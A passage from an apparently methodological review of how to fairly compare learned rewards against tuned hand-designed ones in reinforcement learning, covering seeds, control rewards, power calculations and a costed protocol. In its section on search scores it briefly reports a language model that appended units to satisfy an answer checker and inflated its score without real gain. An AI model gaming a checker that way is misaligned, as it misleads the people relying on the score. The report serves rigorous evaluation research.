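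They recommend at least ten seeds for tests this small. DeepScaleR, one of the models they compared, scored 37.0% on AIME 2024, and the model it was trained from scored 28.7%. The standard error of this difference is about 8 points with one evaluation per model and about 2.6 with ten, so only the repeated evaluation gives good evidence of an improvement. Strong gains had been reported for Open-RS1, which was trained from the same model, but it scored only 28.9%. The seeds change only the sampled answers, so they don't measure how much a second training run with the same reward would differ.

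The standardised evaluation also gives a better estimate of how much correct rewards can improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The first three trained models in the table are Qwen2.5-Math-7B after reinforcement learning, and the last is Qwen's own instruction-tuned version.

| Model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3 | 20.7 | 8.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | 76.9 | 22.7 | 10.7 |
| LIMR | 76.5 | 30.7 | 7.8 |
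| Oat-Zero | 79.4 | 28.0 | 8.8 |
| Instruction-tuned | 82.9 | 15.7 | 10.7 |

The three reinforcement learning methods gained 12 to 15 points on MATH-500, so training on checkable answers still helps when the starting score is fair. But all three scored lower on that test than the instruction-tuned version, a more demanding baseline than the untrained model. On AIME 2025, none of them improved by more than 2 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to older tests. The newer test may also be too hard for modest progress to show, since 2 points on its 30 problems is less than one additional correct answer.

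## What a credible comparison requires

The eight cases differ in what tilted the comparison and in how much an audit or re-run changed.

| Case | What tilted the comparison | What the audit or re-run changed |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences, with the hand-designed reward as judge | Measure and seeds: the shipped reward usually supplied both the labels and the score, and some human results came from one run | Some learned rewards failed to train new agents |
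| How much a hand-designed reward improves when it is tuned | Tuning budget: papers use the baseline's weights as shipped | Tuning the weights added up to 61% on Humanoid and nothing on Ant |
| Eureka's claim to beat expert-written rewards | Opponent and tuning budget: up to 400 candidates against one shipped reward | The average search lost to the shipped reward on all five tasks of a re-run |
| Language-model reward design under one protocol | Tuning budget and environment: each paper chose its own | REvolve led on most suites, and the other published methods overlapped |
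| Offline datasets on which a constant reward is enough | Environment: the recordings largely determined the behaviour | Removing the reward cost less than 5% on 10 of 17 datasets |
| A simple reward network that was undertuned | Tuning budget: the older network had poor training settings | Its 11.6-point deficit became a 4.6-point lead |
| Rewards learned from demonstrations | Environment and measure: episode endings gave hints, and researchers chose settings by the true reward | Adversarial imitation fell from first place to last when its settings came from other tasks |
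| Length and random rewards in language model training | Opponent, measure and seeds: low starting scores, no control reward, small tests | A rule about length matched a learned reward, and random rewards produced much of the gain in mathematics |

Only some of these results overturn a claim. The undertuned network does so most clearly, because better training on the same labels removed the reported lead. The length rule also undermines an explanation, since the improvement did not require a learned reward. In the first, third and fourth rows, researchers had hardly ever compared the learned rewards with good hand-designed ones, so the learned rewards may still be better. The weight-tuning experiments do not refute any particular paper, but they show how much improvement can be missed without tuning.

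### Tuning both sides

*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the danger of an untuned baseline with an imaginary new algorithm called DeepQ. On the spacecraft task LunarLander, DeepQ appears far better than a freely available version of DQN whose settings come from another environment. Retuning DQN for LunarLander improves it so much that DeepQ no longer appears far better.

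They also re-examined a real comparison on HalfCheetah, in which SAC had clearly beaten an older algorithm, DDPG. They used 30 runs instead of the original five. With tuned settings, DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better, as long as neither algorithm began with a phase of random actions. SAC's published code examples included a 10,000-step phase of this kind, which the SAC paper did not mention. The phase improved both algorithms.

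Patterson and colleagues say that, at a minimum, every method should get the same number of settings to try. In reward learning, this has to include the weights of the hand-designed reward. If a method trains 40 policies to find its reward, a search over the hand-designed reward's weights should also train 40, and both searches should be able to change the same algorithm settings. This roughly doubles the compute needed for searching.

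Giving each side the same number of training runs is an imperfect definition of fairness. A search over three weights may find nothing new after 15 runs, while a language model can keep adding terms. Researchers can show this by reporting how good each side's best reward is after 5, 10, 20 and 40 runs, which takes only a few extra runs to test the intermediate winners. The shipped reward may also have a long, unrecorded history of tuning. Patterson and colleagues would rather risk giving the baseline a small advantage, because researchers always understand their own method better.

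The budget should also cover the baseline's code. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) ran three published implementations of the TRPO algorithm on HalfCheetah with the same settings and got average returns of 1,939, 834 and 205. They recommend checking that a baseline reaches its originally reported performance before comparing anything with it.

### Control rewards

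A control reward takes little compute because it needs no search. Ten trainings with a zero reward and ten with random rewards on each of eight tasks come to 160 trainings. These controls are worth running even when agents learn by acting, because we can't assume that an agent without information about the task will fail. Researchers did not know in advance that Hopper would learn to stay upright from a classifier that had learned nothing, or that random rewards would raise a language model's mathematics score.

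Patterson and colleagues also recommend including a policy that acts at random. When one of them submitted an early paper on the card game hearts, a reviewer complained that the results were hard to interpret without a random player. Adding one showed that the learning agent and the other baselines were all strong.

Controls need as much statistical care as the method itself. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of language models trained on random rewards, counts each training run as one observation, because testing a single run on 200 questions does not produce 200 independent training results. It also reports a correction for its 290 statistical tests. Without a correction, an average of 14 or 15 tests would look significant at the 5% level even if random rewards had no effect.

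### Search scores, final scores and new tasks

A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidate also favours candidates that exploit flaws in the score. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) describes an experiment in which a language model learned to append the units that an answer checker required. Its score appeared to rise by 99%, with no real gain. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about training language models on a small budget, describes a reward that rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

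Researchers should separate the score that guides the search from the score they report. At a minimum, they should retrain the winning candidate with new seeds and test it from new starting positions. If the search score only approximates the goal, a different measure is better, though it may require human judges or extra sensors. If the task score is the goal, optimising it is legitimate, and new seeds and starting positions are enough.

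Researchers also fit a method to its tasks as they develop it, even if they never look at the final scores of individual policies. Holding some tasks back until the method is finished protects against this. Patterson and colleagues describe a precedent in Atari research, where the original proposal was to tune on five of 57 games and keep the settings for the rest. Holding tasks back leaves fewer for development, and the held-out tasks lose their value once researchers start changing the method in response to results on them.

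The number of tasks also limits how far a result generalises. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares agents with and without memory on small maps, using 64 new maps for the final test. For the agent without memory, uncertainty from the choice of maps alone exceeded the target of 5 percentage points, so adding seeds could not have achieved that precision. Similarly, if the benefit of a learned reward varied between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points, averaging over eight tasks would give an estimate for similar tasks with a standard error of 3.5 points, even with unlimited seeds.

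### Watching the policies and counting the hours

On the Swimmer task, Henderson and colleagues found that an agent can get a return of about 130 by curling up and flailing. The learning curve rises as if the agent were learning to swim, and it is obvious only on video that it isn't. Watching video takes little time compared with training, as the 257 rated clips in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* show.

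The usual objection to such ratings is that they depend on taste. Researchers can reduce the problem by recruiting raters from outside the team, hiding which reward produced each clip, picking the clips at random and reporting how well the raters agreed. The clips should include some from policies trained on the hand-designed reward.

Reward learning is also supposed to save people's time, so a comparison should report human hours as well as compute. A learned reward that only matches a hand-designed one may still be a success if it took an hour of untrained labour instead of a week of an engineer's time. In the 2017 preference experiments, people spent about five to eight hours giving preferences for one Atari game. An engineer could do a lot of reward tuning in that time, but few papers report the hours spent on the hand-designed reward.

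Keeping a log takes almost no effort. But an hour of an expert's time is not equivalent to an hour of a contractor's, so the log should distinguish between time spent writing code, writing prompts, labelling and watching results.

### How many runs a difference needs

Researchers have known for years that they often use too few runs. Henderson and colleagues trained TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, with different seeds but otherwise identical settings, and split the runs into two groups of five. The difference between the groups was statistically significant ($p = 0.0016$). Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, report a similar false positive, with $p = 0.031$ for two sets of five runs of the same algorithm.

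Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. Most earlier papers on this benchmark had used three or five runs. The researchers repeatedly drew small groups from their 100 runs to see how much a published median score depends on luck. They concluded that reliable comparisons of medians would take 50 to 100 runs. They also found that the algorithm CURL had seemed better than the algorithm DER because CURL was scored under a more generous rule, based on maximum scores. Under the same rule, DER scored far higher than CURL had.

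Researchers can calculate the necessary number of runs in advance. Suppose the scores on both sides have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, and the true gain is $d$. With $n$ runs per side, the difference between the averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. A two-sided test at the 5% level reports a difference when the observed one is larger than 1.96 standard errors. For this to happen 80% of the time, which statisticians call a power of 80%, the true gain has to lie another 0.84 standard errors higher, at 2.80. Setting $d = 2.80\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives

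$$n = 2 \times 2.80^2 \left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2 \approx 15.7 \left(\frac{\sigma}{d}\right)^2.$$

| True gain, in standard deviations | Runs per side |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 7 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.25 | 252 |

With a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a gain of 6 points takes 44 runs per side. Five runs per side can reliably detect only gains of about 1.8 standard deviations or more. The true limit is closer to 2 standard deviations, because the formula assumes $\sigma$ is known, and five runs estimate it poorly.

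Small experiments also exaggerate the gains they find. If the true gain is half a standard deviation, a test with five runs per side detects it only about 12% of the time. To be significant, the observed difference must be at least 1.24 standard deviations, two and a half times the true gain. A literature made up mostly of significant results will therefore overstate small improvements.

Too few runs can also hide a real advantage. *Procedural Adversarial Learning* (2026) used five seeds to compare a new method with its baselines in one noisy environment and found no significant difference. A simulation based on those runs showed that the test would detect a 1.5-fold difference only 33% of the time with five seeds, but 84% of the time with 15. A new test with 15 seeds found a significant advantage over every baseline.

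To use the formula, researchers need an estimate of $\sigma$, and a small pilot experiment tends to make it too low. In an example from Colas and colleagues, the correct number of runs is 17 per side, but an unlucky pilot with five runs leads to an estimate of seven. They recommend at least 20 pilot runs, and somewhat more final runs than the formula gives.

Researchers can spread the runs over several tasks if their claim concerns only the average gain on those tasks. Five runs on each of 20 tasks make 100 for each reward, enough to detect an average gain of 0.4 standard deviations, but they give little information about any single task. Using the same seeds for both rewards can also help, because an easy or difficult starting situation then affects both. If the paired scores have a correlation of 0.5, half as many runs are needed. The reduction is probably smaller when the two rewards soon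 lead the agents into different situations.

### When the average hides failed runs

The formula assumes roughly bell-shaped scores, which are uncommon in reinforcement learning. Tanaka and Mahmood (2026), in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO and SAC 100 times on each of 59 tasks. Only about 32% of the score distributions were compatible with a normal distribution. On a pendulum task, 30% of the PPO runs failed. At that rate, a set of five runs would include no failures 17% of the time, and a set of three runs 34% of the time.

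Agarwal and colleagues recommend summarising scores from many tasks by the interquartile mean, which is the average of all the pooled runs after dropping the lowest and highest quarters. For example, the normalised scores 0.2, 0.6, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.3, 1.8 and 12 have an ordinary mean of 2.4, mostly because of the 12, which resembles Eureka's extreme score for opening a cabinet. Their interquartile mean is 1.1, the average of the middle four scores. The interquartile mean varies less from experiment to experiment than the median, so it needs fewer runs.

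On a single task, however, the interquartile mean can hide failed runs. If 30 of 100 runs fail, dropping the lowest 25 and the highest 25 leaves only five failures among the 50 runs that are averaged. Patterson and colleagues, who saw DQN occasionally fail catastrophically in nearly every environment they tested, make the same objection. They consider the interquartile mean most useful across collections of tasks, where some are trivial and others almost impossible. Tanaka and Mahmood suggest reporting the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile for each task, which would have revealed the failed pendulum runs.

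A bootstrap interval shows how uncertain such a summary is without assuming a bell-shaped distribution. A program draws $n$ scores at random from the $n$ recorded ones, allowing repeats, and calculates the summary. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. When there are several tasks, a stratified bootstrap draws separately within each task, so every task keeps its share of the runs.

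The bootstrap relies on the recorded runs to represent all possible runs, which three or five runs cannot do well. When Colas and colleagues compared an algorithm with itself using small samples, the bootstrap produced false positives about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. They advise against using it with fewer than 20 runs and prefer Welch's t-test, which allows for unequal variances. Agarwal and colleagues found that stratified bootstrap intervals over 26 games were accurate with ten runs per game but too narrow with three.

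### Which part of the experiment to repeat

Retraining one finished reward many times measures that reward precisely but gives little information about the method that produced it. Suppose the rewards found by different searches vary in quality with a standard deviation of 10 points, and repeated trainings on the same reward vary by another 10. One search with 20 retrainings estimates the method's average with a standard error of 10.2 points. Ten searches with two retrainings each also use 20 final trainings, but reduce the standard error to 3.9. The same reasoning applies to collecting new sets of preference labels or demonstrations.

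*Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) measured these sources of variation separately by combining three independently collected batches of training data with eight seeds. The seeds accounted for at most 10% of the variation, and most of it came from the data and remaining differences between runs. The proportions will differ in reward learning, but an experiment that changes only the final seed cannot measure them.

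Recent practice is mixed. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) compares methods for training language models with three seeds and concludes that its gains show "strong robustness". *PowerZooJax* (2026), a benchmark for controlling power systems, uses five seeds and reports bootstrap intervals and a paired test. The test pairs matching episodes, although all episodes from one seed evaluate the same policy. If it paired only the five seeds, it could not reach the 5% level, because the lowest possible $p$-value would be 2/32, or 0.0625.

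*CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, gives an argument for limiting the number of seeds. Its average confidence interval narrowed from about 40% with three seeds to 22% with five, and more seeds narrowed it little on most tasks. But on two tasks, the interval was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs had agreed by chance. *CRAX* uses ten seeds, which is a reasonable compromise for finding large differences but not for confirming a small gain.

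### Cost, overfitting and practical claims

Compute is the most serious obstacle to these norms. Agarwal and colleagues cite an estimate that five runs on each of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days on one graphics processor. At 63 runs per game, each method compared would need more than 12,000 days, which only a few companies could supply.

Agarwal and colleagues accept experiments with three to ten runs, provided that researchers report the uncertainty. Patterson and colleagues are stricter, arguing that a group without enough compute for a study should choose a different one, just as an animal laboratory with money for only one rat would have to. This advice is practical in reward learning, because researchers have tested thousands of rewards on grids with food and water, and a small group can do hundreds of runs there. Such a study can show whether a method beats a tuned reward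 on a simple task, though not whether it would do so on a robot.

A more informative measure can also reduce the amount of evaluation needed. *Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) found that two systems tied on about 75% of test cases when the measure was success or failure. Comparing how quickly they made progress reduced ties to about 35%. But this requires a judgment that faster is better, and it does not reduce the differences between training runs.

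Another objection to a common benchmark is that everyone optimizes for the same target. Patterson and colleagues warn that reviewers who insist on ever higher benchmark scores encourage tricks that work only on those benchmarks. Held-out tasks help prevent overfitting within a single paper, but a field that reuses the same tasks for years can still overfit to them. However, designers may adjust new tasks until a familiar algorithm works, and researchers must retune every baseline for them. Regularly replacing some of a benchmark's tasks would be a sensible compromise if its maintainers also published scores for a tuned hand-designed reward.

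Beating the unmodified shipped reward can be a fair practical result, since most practitioners start from that reward. Patterson and colleagues likewise accept default settings when the question is which of two software packages to use. Researchers need only describe such a result accurately, as an improvement over a named version of the shipped reward, without making claims about human experts.

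### A protocol for claiming "better than hand-designed"

Suppose a team wants to show that its method produces better rewards than hand design on 12 simulated robot tasks, each with a clear success rate. The team uses four tasks for development and holds back the other eight. Before starting, it writes down the claim, the final measure and the smallest gain worth detecting, here half the standard deviation between searches.

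1. **Develop both sides.** The new method and a weight-tuning program for hand-designed rewards each get 20 searches on the development tasks, with 40 policy trainings per search. The team then freezes both procedures.
2. **Measure the spread.** Each side runs 20 more searches on these tasks and retrains every winner five times. If the scores vary more than expected, the team increases the number of searches in step 5.
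3. **Train the simple baselines.** On each held-out task, the team trains 40 policies on the unchanged shipped reward and ten each on a zero reward, a random reward and the task score.
4. **Give people equal time.** An engineer from outside the team has four hours per task to watch the policies trained on the shipped reward and rewrite its terms. A user of the new method also has four hours, to write a task description or compare clips.
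5. **Search.** Each side runs eight independent searches per held-out task. Both sides get the same kind of feedback and may change the learning rate and discount factor within the same limits.
6. **Test the winners.** The team retrains each winning reward five times and measures success from new starting positions. Outside raters judge randomly chosen clips without knowing which reward produced them.

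| Stage | Calculation | Policy trainings |
|---|---|---|
| Development | 2 sides × 20 searches × 40 | 1,600 |
| Measuring the spread | 2 sides × 20 searches × 45 | 1,800 |
| Unchanged shipped reward | 8 tasks × 40 | 320 |
| Zero, random and task-score rewards | 3 rewards × 8 tasks × 10 | 240 |
| Main searches | 2 sides × 8 tasks × 8 searches × 40 | 5,120 |
| Retraining the winners | 2 sides × 8 tasks × 8 searches × 5 | 640 |
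| **Total** | | **9,720** |

The formula requires 63 searches per side for the average gain across the eight tasks, so 64 is just enough. The total number of trainings is large but not unusual, since Eureka's searches could use up to 11,600 on its 29 tasks. A smaller research group could look only for gains of a full standard deviation, which would require two searches per task on each side and reduce the last two stages from 5,760 trainings to 1,440.

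The team reports the average difference in success rate with a 95% interval, the results for each task, the number of failed searches, the raters' judgments and the hours spent on each side. If the whole interval lies above zero, the learned rewards were better than the tuned hand-designed ones on these tasks. One engineer per task is a small sample of human designers, so a claim about engineers in general would require several per task.
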